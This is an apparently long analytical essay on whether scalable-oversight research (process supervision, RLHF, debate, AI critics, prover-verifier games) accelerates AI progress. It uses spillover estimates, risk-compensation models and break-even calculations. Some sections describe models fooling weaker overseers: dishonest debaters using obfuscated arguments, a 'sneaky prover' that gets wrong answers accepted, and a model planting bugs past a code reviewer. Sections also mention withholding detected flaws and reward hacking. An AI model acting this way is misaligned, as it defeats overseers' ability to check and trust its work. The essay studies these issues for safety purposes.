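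Progress on the MATH problems was also rapid before process supervision. By Lightman's account, the best system solved 6.9% of them when the test came out, and Google's Minerva reached 50.3% with more mathematical training data and other techniques. OpenAI's experiment added another 28 percentage points. About 19 of those came from using GPT-4 with a simple majority vote, and 9 came from scoring each step. An outcome reward model could have supplied about 3 of those 9.

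The clearest link between this work and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is the people who worked on both. OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 names 21 "foundational contributors", four of whom (Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever) co-wrote the process supervision paper. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that MathGen is considered instrumental to the company's reasoning models. All Global News' rewrite of that article, under the same title, describes a step between MathGen and o1, in which OpenAI set up an "Agents" team under Daniel Selsam after advances in 2023 and the team's work fed into o1.

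It is much less clear whether the method itself carried over. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Akkaya said that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to think before answering. Lightman recalled that his group had built "bespoke systems" for mathematics, and that the new approach convinced him when a model trained that way scored higher than all of them. The model would also change its approach when it got stuck, which he had doubted a language model would ever do. He didn't say which systems he meant, but his most recent published work on mathematics had been on process reward models. If the bespoke systems included those, o1 outperformed process supervision rather than building on it.

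The same interview suggests that OpenAI would have developed o1 without the step labels. Brown, who had previously done research on poker, joined OpenAI with the idea that language models, like game-playing programs, should benefit from more time to think. He described years of attempts, many of which failed, and said the leadership kept funding them because it was convinced that something in this direction had to work. Given that commitment, losing one line of research would probably have delayed o1 by less time than that research took.

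OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, after giving up on process reward models and training with outcome rewards instead. The short gap is weaker evidence than it seems that another lab would soon have made the same advance without OpenAI, because DeepSeek already knew from o1 that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model. Without o1, it might have taken longer to commit to the idea. R1 does show that such a model can be built without labels for individual reasoning steps.

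This makes the speed-up from process supervision hard to estimate but probably small. Reasoning models were a real jump, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability began rising faster around the time they appeared. Even if MathGen's work on step scores brought o1 forward by two months, which seems generous given how many other people were working towards it, AI as a whole would have moved forward by less than that, because larger computing clusters, better chips and new training data would not have arrived any sooner. A more realistic guess is a few weeks or less, with much of it due to the experience the researchers gained and little to the method they published.

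### Why sooner might be worse

If AI arrives a few weeks sooner, people who want to make it safe have a few weeks less to prepare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if development runs twice as fast, better systems replace each generation of models in half the time. Safety researchers then have half as long to study each generation, so they know less by the time any given level of capability arrives. If the dangers grow with capability, development becomes less safe at every stage.

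The argument is about a faster pace of progress, though, and many cases of spillover are one-off advances. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous systems are two years away and that developers will then spend six months in the stage where the systems are dangerous but people can still study and correct them. A discovery that saves a month today cuts the time to prepare from 24 months to 23 and leaves the dangerous stage at six. If the pace doubles permanently, the time to prepare falls to 12 months and the dangerous stage to three. Christiano's estimates for ChatGPT reflect this difference, since he thought a lasting rise in investment would matter more than a one-year rise.

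Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise an objection to their own view. Alignment research may depend on frontier models, because findings about weak models often don't apply to strong ones and because strong models can help with the research. If so, slower AI progress also slows safety progress, which makes a delay less valuable than it seems.

Christiano goes further and argues that holding back a method like RLHF can make later progress more abrupt. Without RLHF, models would look less capable than they are, so companies would invest less for a while. When someone eventually discovered this untapped potential, called an overhang, investment and capability would rise quickly. He would prefer that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because companies would then have less room to scale up suddenly afterwards.

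The argument depends on when useful safety work happens. Christiano expects most of it to come late, once models are capable enough to show the failures that researchers worry about, such as deceiving their overseers. On this view, a week lost close to the danger would set safety work back much more than a week lost in 2018, when little of it was going on. Delaying RLHF would gain time early but lose more useful time later. He thought the overhang and related effects would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

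There is some evidence that ability can build up unused in this way. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large jump in contest mathematics through reinforcement learning alone, starting from an existing base model. If every developer had avoided research on reasoning for another two years, base models would have kept improving, and the first company to try it would probably have seen an even larger jump.

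But an overhang cancels a delay only if the later rush makes up for all of it, and Christiano gave no figures for that. Companies can't quickly build data centres or hire experienced staff, so some of the delay should remain. He also assumed that a surge of investment was coming anyway, whereas Habryka feared that it would bring in competitors who would then stay. Christiano's argument applies best to methods that reveal what a model can already do. A method that gives models new abilities uses up no overhang, so researchers can't excuse its spillover in the same way.

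Christiano applied the argument only to some kinds of acceleration. He was more sympathetic to the view that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models early to study their problems. Building them early speeds up AI much more, because capability is the direct aim, and most of the research this allows could wait until larger models exist anyway.

### When AI speeds up the research

When Christiano and Habryka were arguing, people did nearly all the research in the field. Three years later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic, where AI did much of it. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times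 and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. It also reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing was not the cause.

The main public measurement is an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge which figure to believe. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds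 better AI) adds that the speed-up becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

At these rates, the weeks at issue in 2023 look small. A company working at twice the old pace gains an extra 52 weeks of old-pace progress every year, and one working at 1.3 times that pace gains about 16. Habryka's highest estimate for the whole effect of ChatGPT was also 16 weeks, but as a single gain. So if Anthropic's pace is typical of the leading developers, a one-off advance from oversight research adds little to the acceleration already under way. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in response to the report that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks grow.

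At the faster pace, a discovery equal to four weeks of progress at the old rate now saves only two weeks, and rivals with AI researchers of their own should take less time to find it independently. Both effects make spillover less harmful. But by Christiano's own reasoning, each week matters more as models get closer to being dangerous, so losing two weeks now could do more harm than losing four weeks in 2018.

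The more serious worry is that some oversight methods could raise the pace itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to explain the doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Researchers mostly improve algorithms, which are only one source of progress beside computing power, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing doesn't grow any faster, then:

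speed-up in algorithms = square root of speed-up in labour

Labour would therefore have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra's rough estimate rises to ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of up to 12 times in informal polls, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence, so they add little support for Cotra's estimate.

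In Cotra's model, even a modest increase in AI researchers' productivity noticeably speeds up progress. Suppose a better grader for research work makes AI-assisted researchers 10% more productive (an invented figure). Algorithms would then improve about 5% faster (the square root of 1.1 is about 1.05), adding about two and a half weeks of algorithmic progress a year. That is within Christiano's range for the whole effect of ChatGPT, and the gain would recur each year until other developers caught up or the easy ideas ran out. His estimate of under 1% leaves out gains like this because it is based on the number of people working on safety, not on how a method changes AI researchers' productivity.

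Scalable oversight is a plausible source of such gains because AI progress appears to have been fastest on work that is easy to check. METR's index covers work of this kind, and Epoch AI likewise warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Developers can train models heavily on checkable work because a program supplies the reward. A reliable way to judge work that no program can check, such as a research plan, would give them a reward for that work too. A scalable oversight method that worked could therefore speed up AI research considerably more than process supervision did, which mostly improved results on problems that already had an answer key.

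## Weighing a safety gain against faster progress

An oversight method that makes powerful AI safer but brings it two weeks sooner is worth developing only if the extra safety outweighs the lost time. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks argued online about how researchers should weigh the two.

Christiano argued that the important question is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. He therefore rejected the claim that faster progress improves safety by producing smarter systems that better understand what people want. Reaching that level sooner doesn't help, he argued, because the weaker systems before it would not have killed anyone deliberately. He accepted that smarter systems make fewer honest mistakes, such as crashing a car or misreading a military crisis, but he thought such mistakes were a small part of the potential harm. So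 both men considered faster progress a drawback, but they disagreed about how to respond to it.

### Two rules for choosing projects

Christiano's rule is roughly a subtraction:

score = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the amount of safety progress worth giving up to avoid one unit of acceleration. Christiano measured progress in units that take similar amounts of work to achieve, and compared a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability with one that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability. If a unit of capability causes a unit of acceleration, the first project scores 10 − X and the second scores 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. Christiano gave no value for X, but he clearly thought it was well below 9.

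Hendrycks took the ratio of safety to capabilities as the underlying goal, but he didn't want researchers to make decisions by estimating it. A driver's goal is to get home safely, for example, but following the rule "never drive after drinking" works better than judging one's own fitness to drive each evening. Hendrycks thought safety researchers were in a similar position because they are uncertain about the effects of their work, companies have large incentives to build superhuman models, and competition and motivated reasoning distort people's judgement. He therefore wanted researchers to aim for minimal spillover.

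Hendrycks thought this mattered more as the field grew. Many researchers can follow an instruction to avoid measurable gains in general capability. If they are told instead to pursue such gains whenever these should reduce risk later, each researcher has to judge their own case. He thought some alignment teams were already speeding up AI substantially as a result. He admitted that he might be unusually risk-averse and that researchers wouldn't always meet his standard.

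Christiano replied that avoiding all safety work with spillover would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He wanted a quantitative argument and hadn't seen even a rough calculation that justified so much emphasis on spillover. He also thought most of the good reasons for following strict moral rules, whatever the consequences, didn't apply here. In his view, if the hype around ChatGPT did harm, people should object to a company deliberately creating hype, not to the research that made the product work better.

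Christiano's rule better describes what researchers should want. Taken literally, a ratio would rank a project with no spillover above every project with some, even if its safety benefit were tiny. But Hendrycks had good reason not to trust researchers to apply a rule like Christiano's, and Christiano's reply doesn't really address motivated reasoning. A team whose method has just raised a benchmark score has professional and commercial reasons to believe the method also helps with safety. Hendrycks's rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide how much spillover counts as minimal.

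### What counts as a capability

They also disagreed about which research has spillover. Hendrycks listed several areas that he thought had little or none, including most work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), honesty and transparency. Christiano thought this was wrong for any such work that succeeds in practice, because unreliable models and confidently false answers are major obstacles to selling AI products. Fixing these problems therefore makes AI more valuable.

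Hendrycks answered that being more valuable is different from being more capable. By general capabilities he meant broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficient learning. He also distinguished honesty from truthfulness. A model that has the wrong date in its training data and reports it sincerely is honest but inaccurate. Making it accurate would improve its capabilities, but getting it to report what it believes would not. Christiano complained that people used "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, and he found that meaning too vague to support a rule against improving capabilities.

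Hendrycks argued that measurements should determine whether a method counts as safety or capabilities work. Research on adversarial robustness tended to lower accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, so he counted it as safety work. If it ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he expected many capabilities researchers to take it up and thought safety researchers should move on to something else.

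The definition makes little difference for process reward models, which improved mathematical reasoning and so count as spillover on either view. It matters more for a tool that only shows a reviewer where a report has gone wrong. The tool would make an AI product easier to sell without making the model smarter, so Hendrycks's rule would allow it. But his definition leaves out the investment that better sales attract, and Habryka's case against RLHF relied largely on such investment. Hendrycks recognised this indirect effect but thought it was very small compared with the effect of direct work on capabilities. He also thought that the same worry would count against even public discussion of AI risk, which can attract investment too.

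Hendrycks and Mazeika had already turned this approach into advice for individual projects. They said researchers should measure how much a method advances its safety goal, then test whether it can also raise general ability, using standard measures such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, so a new method makes differential progress only if it detects anomalies better than models of that accuracy normally do. The most cautious researchers would also show that the method hardly changed accuracy.

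By this standard, OpenAI's process supervision experiment, which scored only accuracy, measured half of what it needed to.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to reduce the loss of capability from safety features, so that future developers include more of them. They want this lower alignment tax without extra general ability as a side effect. They also discuss the objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier, but they reply only that the field should be on its guard, as other industries are. The objection deserves a fuller answer, because developers could respond to a safety gain in ways that cancel it, even if the method had no spillover.

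### When developers give the gain back

Risk compensation is a familiar idea from road safety. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises several findings, including the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 result that drivers became more aggressive after seatbelt laws, which offset part of the benefit. Later researchers linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. Other studies of drivers have found little or no compensation, so the size of the effect must be measured case by case.

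For AI, the best-known analysis is the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) made available as an interactive tool in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, introduces it by supposing that researchers discover how to align many AI systems at low cost and every company learns how to do it. The group then asks how the systems on the market could be as risky as before a few years later.

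The model starts from a curve showing the best performance a company can get at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But the company can move along the new curve and give up some of the added safety for more performance. Competition pushes it to do this, and in some cases the whole safety gain disappears.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how. Suppose a single developer chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, and gets a benefit equal to C if nothing goes wrong. The chance of disaster is C ÷ S, where S stands for the safety work done so far. The developer maximises:

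expected benefit = C × (1 − C ÷ S)

The best choice is C = S ÷ 2. If S is 60, the developer picks a capability of 30 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Safety research then raises S to 100. The chance of disaster would fall to 30% at the old capability, but the developer now picks a capability of 50, which brings the chance back to 50%.

The result changes if the developer can't make its system as capable as it would like. If no one knows how to build a system with a capability above 40, the chance of disaster falls to 40%, and half of the safety gain remains. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit a performance boundary, the point where further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. A company already at the boundary can't increase performance, so any safety improvement reduces risk.

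Modeling Cooperation concludes from this that safety improvements may help most when companies don't care much about safety, because such companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. A small improvement may encourage companies that hold back for safety reasons to push performance further, so with these companies only the largest improvements are sure to help. Anthropic did hold back in the past, by keeping its early assistant off the market before ChatGPT, but that doesn't show how much performance companies are holding back now.

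Safety research can even increase risk if the developer has something to lose. In the calculation above, suppose the developer also values what it already has at 20 and would lose it in a disaster. It is then more cautious, choosing a capability of 20 when S is 60, for a 33% chance of disaster. When S rises to 100, it chooses 40, and the chance of disaster rises to 40%. Similarly, few people died in plane crashes when planes were too dangerous for most people to fly in. This result depends on capability having no upper limit. Modeling Cooperation found a similar effect in its competitive model, but only under restrictive assumptions that it considers highly unlikely in practice.

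The model does not cover the case most relevant here, in which the safety improvement itself moves the performance boundary. In that case, Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation, though probably less than among companies far from the boundary. For a method with spillover, being at the boundary therefore offers less protection than it first seems to.

### When more capability makes systems safer

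Spillover that makes training more efficient has much the same effect as cheaper computing, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, analysed in a related model. Companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Safety depends on three quantities:

- α, how fast safety improves with computing spent on safety;
- β, how fast performance improves with computing spent on performance;
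- θ, how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Say α and β are both 0.5 and a company quadruples both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the odds halve, so an 80% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 67%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 41% and the chance becomes 85%. Companies in the model can also change how they divide their spending, but this doesn't change the direction of the result. Among identical competitors, cheaper computing reduces safety exactly when θ is greater than α ÷ β.

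A low or negative θ resembles a negative alignment tax. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both safe and capable. If oversight works like this, spillover and safety reinforce each other, as supporters of the adoption position hope. But if Steven Byrnes is right that the alignment tax of process-based oversight will rise steeply as systems become more capable, θ is high and spillover makes matters worse.

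### How much of the gain might disappear

The closest thing to a number for risk compensation in AI comes from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Li Gan, an economist, models three labs racing through an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. The labs share the risk of catastrophe, but each also wants to win a commercial prize. Gan then makes safety research more productive and calculates how much faster the labs choose to go:

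| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe risk if labs kept their old research effort | Risk after labs respond | Share of gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 29% |

In this model, labs offset about a quarter to a third of the safety gain. When safety research is twice as productive, the labs reach the model's maximum research effort, which limits how much more of the gain they can offset. Gan stresses that the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate real risk. The 75% starting figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that half of each lab's computing goes to capability research.

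Competition is the main reason the simulated labs move so fast. If an agreement set the pace for all three labs, the initial risk would be about 6% instead of 75%. They would still speed up slightly when safety research became 25% more productive, but their risk would fall to about 5%.

Two other studies are consistent with this general picture, but neither measures how much safety companies give back. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This is some evidence that people respond to competition as the models assume, though company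 boards may behave differently from experiment participants.

Developers may also respond to spillover by spending more on safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Buck Shlegeris, considers a developer that wants safety but has a dangerous competitor a year behind. If extra capability brings diminishing returns, this developer spends more of its resources on safety as it becomes more capable. Shlegeris notes that the effect is weaker in practice because advances soon spread to other companies, which would shrink the lead that lets the developer slow down.

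This reasoning assumes that the developer looks for the most safety for the least sacrifice. Shlegeris thinks companies will often act under pressure from regulators, staff or the public, who may have different ideas about what is safe. A company in that position adopts whatever satisfies its critics. It might give up a real safety gain because nobody outside noticed it, or keep a burdensome measure that does little.

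### When safety money leaks into capability

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) considers a fund that pays for alignment research, though some of the money speeds up capabilities instead. An intermediary would arrange cooperation between AI companies, charge a fee for each deal and put the fees into the fund. The funded research would have to produce enough knowledge about safety before the leading company would deploy a dangerous system.

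If too much of the money leaks, a larger fund can't help, because the extra capability arrives too fast for the extra safety to catch up. The critical leakage level is:

critical leakage = a ÷ (a + b)

The quantity a is larger when there is more time for safety research before deployment, when capabilities have further to grow, and when each dollar produces more safety knowledge. The quantity b is larger when more safety knowledge is still needed and when leaked money speeds up capabilities more. To use invented figures, the fund can succeed with any leakage below 75% if a is 3 and b is 1, but leakage has to stay below 25% if a is 1 and b is 3.

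Below the critical level, the safety share of the money multiplied by a is greater than the leaked share multiplied by b. This condition has the same form as Christiano's rule, with X equal to b ÷ a. Christiano left open what X depends on. In Kapelko's model, X is higher when dangerous deployment is closer and when more safety work remains.

A stricter version of the model, in which safety knowledge builds up gradually, is less favourable. The time needed to finish the safety work falls only with the square root of funding, while the time until deployment can fall almost in proportion to the leaked money. Quadrupling a very large fund would halve the time needed for safety work but could cut the time until deployment to nearly a quarter. So with any leakage, a large enough fund causes deployment to happen before the safety work is finished.

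Nobody has measured a or b for real alignment research. Kapelko proposes estimating leakage from the correlation between safety work and general capability, using the method from *Safetywashing*, but that correlation doesn't show what share of a grant ends up speeding up AI. Kapelko's main practical advice is to screen each project for leakage before funding it, which makes sense even without a reliable number for the threshold.

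### A break-even example

The pieces can be put together for a single oversight method. The numbers here are illustrative, and the gain and the cost are both in percentage points of catastrophe risk:

gain = chance of adoption × chance it works on dangerous systems × risk cut if it works

cost = weeks of speed-up × share that others wouldn't have caused anyway × added risk per week

Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers adopt an oversight method and a 10% chance that it works on systems capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is adopted and works, it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, so the expected reduction is 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 points. The method also speeds up AI progress by two weeks, but other work would have produced 75% of that speedup anyway. If each lost week adds 0.05 points of risk, the method adds 2 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.025 points. The expected reduction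 is about three times the added risk, so on these numbers the method is worth developing.

Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result:

| Change | Gain | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Chance of working is 2% | 0.016 | 0.025 | No |
| Developers give back 70% of the gain | 0.024 | 0.025 | No, just |
| Developers give back 34%, the highest share in Gan's table | 0.053 | 0.025 | Yes |
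| 75% of the gain is replaceable too | 0.020 | 0.025 | No |

The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to excuse a method's harm because others would soon have developed it anyway, but still take full credit for its safety benefit. Those others would have supplied most of the safety benefit as well as most of the speed-up. The benefit should be discounted less than the speed-up only if others would have developed the part that improves performance and left out the part that helps people supervise. DeepSeek's record suggests that this does happen, which is a reason for safety researchers to concentrate on the parts that companies would neglect.

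The example also assumes that the speed-up happens only once. If the method made AI researchers more productive and saved two weeks every year, the total loss would reach 0.1 points after four years and exceed the gain.

Some of the inputs have better evidence behind them than others:

- Adoption has a historical record. Companies took up RLHF widely, but DeepSeek abandoned process reward models for training its reasoning model, so 80% is optimistic for a method that depends on human step labels.
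- The speed-up has rough estimates by people who knew the work, and two weeks is within their range for a successful method.
- Replaceability has only a few historical cases, such as DeepSeek's R1, and its developers already knew that o1 had succeeded.
- The share that developers give back has Gan's simulation and mixed evidence from other fields.
- The added risk per week comes only from models with assumed inputs.
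- The chance of working on dangerous systems and the size of the risk cut are guesses.

The figure for added risk per week may be much too low. Gan calculates how much risk the labs would avoid by taking one more month over the dangerous period. That works out to about 0.5 percentage points per week if the overall risk is 75%, and about 0.3 if it is 25%. Both are above the break-even value of 0.16, so either would make the method in the example a bad idea. But if the overall risk were that high, a method that worked would probably cut it by more than 1 point. To break even, it would have to cut the risk by about 3 points in the 75% case and 2 in the 25% case. Gan's figures also apply to delays during the dangerous period, and a week lost years earlier may matter less.

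With the original figures, the method breaks even at about a 3% chance of working on dangerous systems. Researchers can't distinguish a 2% chance from a 10% chance by experimenting on current models, and the people best placed to guess are usually those who want to develop the method. Christiano was right to ask for a calculation, but Hendrycks's concern about motivated reasoning fully applies to this estimate. Researchers who use such a calculation to justify a project should at least get the estimate from someone with no stake in the project.

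## Differential progress applied to four oversight agendas

Both weighing rules apply to individual projects, but researchers often argue about scalable oversight as if it were a single project. David Krueger did so in 2023, when he called it mostly capabilities research with a circular safety argument. He still saw two possible reasons to do it. The first is that somebody else will do it anyway, though he urged extreme caution with this argument because one person's choice can greatly affect a field's norms near a tipping point. The second is to use AI assistance as an extra filter, so that a developer deploys a system only if people working alone and people working with AI assistance both judge it safe. A bad assistant could then miss a problem, but it couldn't win approval for a system that unaided people would have rejected, so the circularity would do much less harm.

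One commenter replied that the danger comes from training larger models. On this view, whether a system is smart enough to run a company matters much more than whether anyone gives it the job. Making a model of fixed size more useful might even reduce the risk from models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. The commenter expected reward hacking to end in catastrophe if developers kept building smarter models but could train them only on results they can observe in the world. The commenter therefore preferred a norm against building such models to one against learning to supervise them.

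Krueger answered that the two norms don't conflict, because both depend on people being worried and coordinated enough to restrain themselves. He also thought the training method mattered, since agents might not appear for a long time without reinforcement learning. Another commenter doubted this, because someone could ask a system that only answers questions for the best next action, carry it out, report the result and ask again.

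Another commenter raised the sceptics' usual objection that the work isn't neglected, since companies will make superhuman supervision a top priority once it becomes tractable. The commenter made an exception for supervising specific things connected to human values, such as wellbeing.

The reply about model size is only half convincing, because a method that makes today's model more useful also makes the next, larger one a better investment. But it is another reason to hold the model constant and see whether people supervise it better. The neglectedness objection depends on the method, since companies may build one kind of oversight tool and ignore another. Four questions therefore need separate answers for each agenda:

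- Would others do the work soon anyway?
- Does it raise general ability?
- Does it help people supervise a model of fixed ability?
- Does that help last as models improve?

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner, which gets the reward. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. If one debater claims that a thousand-page audit found no fraud, the other can point to a page that describes fraud, and the judge has to read only that page. In an idealised mathematical version, perfect debaters would let a judge who could only check short proofs alone (problems in the class NP) settle a class of problems thought to be much larger (PSPACE).

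The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a small image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models. The debaters could read a long story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the debate and a question about the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because one would expect persuasive models to mislead people more.

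This is a real gain in supervision at fixed ability, but the judges were weaker mainly because the researchers had hidden the story from them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested judges that had all the material but were less capable. Debate still beat a setup in which a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, but the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. People overseeing a superhuman system may well have access to every document and still not understand them, which is closer to the situation of these less capable judges.

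The evidence on spillover comes from a related method without a judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 77% to 85%. Much of this kind of gain may not come from argument, since Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that a majority vote among the copies accounts for most of it. Companies can therefore get the accuracy more cheaply without debate, and have little commercial reason to develop the version with a human judge. This makes debate research less replaceable than most oversight work, but also less likely to reach a product.

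The main reason to doubt that debate's benefits will last is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can present a long argument in which some step must be wrong, though neither side can find which. Suppose one of an argument's 200 steps is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to a mistake, and every step may look plausible to the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) partly addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proving that under certain stability assumptions an honest debater can win a modified debate without needing much more computing than its opponent. It is still unknown whether real arguments meet those assumptions.

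Some supporters never expected debate to work for arbitrarily powerful systems. In a discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's 2023 plan to automate alignment research, Leike wrote that there had never been good reason to think it would. He expected scalable oversight, together with other methods such as interpretability and adversarial testing, to contribute much to aligning AI systems that do research at roughly human level. If that is the goal, debate has to work only until those systems can help find a better method, but by then they must be trustworthy enough to do so.

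### Critics that find errors

A critic is a model that points out problems in a piece of work and leaves a person to judge it. Critics are simpler to build than debates, and there is better evidence that they help people when the model's ability is held fixed. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) set out a way to test such help. Researchers choose tasks that specialists can do but that neither the model nor non-specialists can do alone, then measure how well the non-specialists do with the model's help. Participants who only chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done without it. The model itself had not changed, so the gain came from combining its knowledge with people's judgement.

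In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Large models could also use criticisms of their own summaries to write better ones. This is the simplest form of spillover, because the criticism goes directly to the model that wrote the summary, without involving a person.

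OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the idea to code. McAleese and colleagues (2024) describe the training in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as a reviewer would.
2. The critic wrote several reviews of the altered code, and contractors compared them, knowing where the inserted bug was.
3. A reward model learned to predict these comparisons, and the critic trained against it.

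The method lets researchers check whether a critique finds a real bug, because they know of at least one in each program. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones, so the contractors mostly helped by rejecting false alarms.

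Critics clearly improve capabilities too. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, and correcting such data makes the next model better. Work on critics is also highly replaceable, since any company that sells a coding agent wants the code to work. OpenAI has since built a reviewer into its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) reports that programmers changed their code in response to about half of the reviewer's comments.

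OpenAI accepted that its code reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop reading a reviewer that wastes their time. A safety researcher would rather have more false alarms and fewer missed bugs. To take invented figures, suppose a change contains ten bugs. Programmers would prefer a reviewer that reports five of them with no false alarms to one that reports nine along with twenty false alarms. But the second reviewer is much safer if a model planted one of the bugs on purpose. Customers will pay for the first kind, so safety researchers can add most by working on the second, especially on tests in which the model writing the code tries to get past the reviewer.

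How long critics remain helpful depends on whether they improve as fast as mistakes become harder to find. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own work on most tasks, even though that work was harder to criticise. But the models also seemed able to detect flaws that they didn't mention, so a model that can detect more flaws won't necessarily report more of them. Developers may drop human reviewers first. If the reviewers mainly filter out false alarms, a developer that trains a second model to do this, as DeepSeek did for proofs, has little reason to keep them.

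### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Critics leave the original work as it is. Prover-verifier games instead train the model that does the work (the prover) to make it easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained in rounds, with three roles:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
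- A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, which makes it harder to fool. Since a confusing but correct solution now looks like a trick, the helpful prover does best by writing solutions that are plainly correct.

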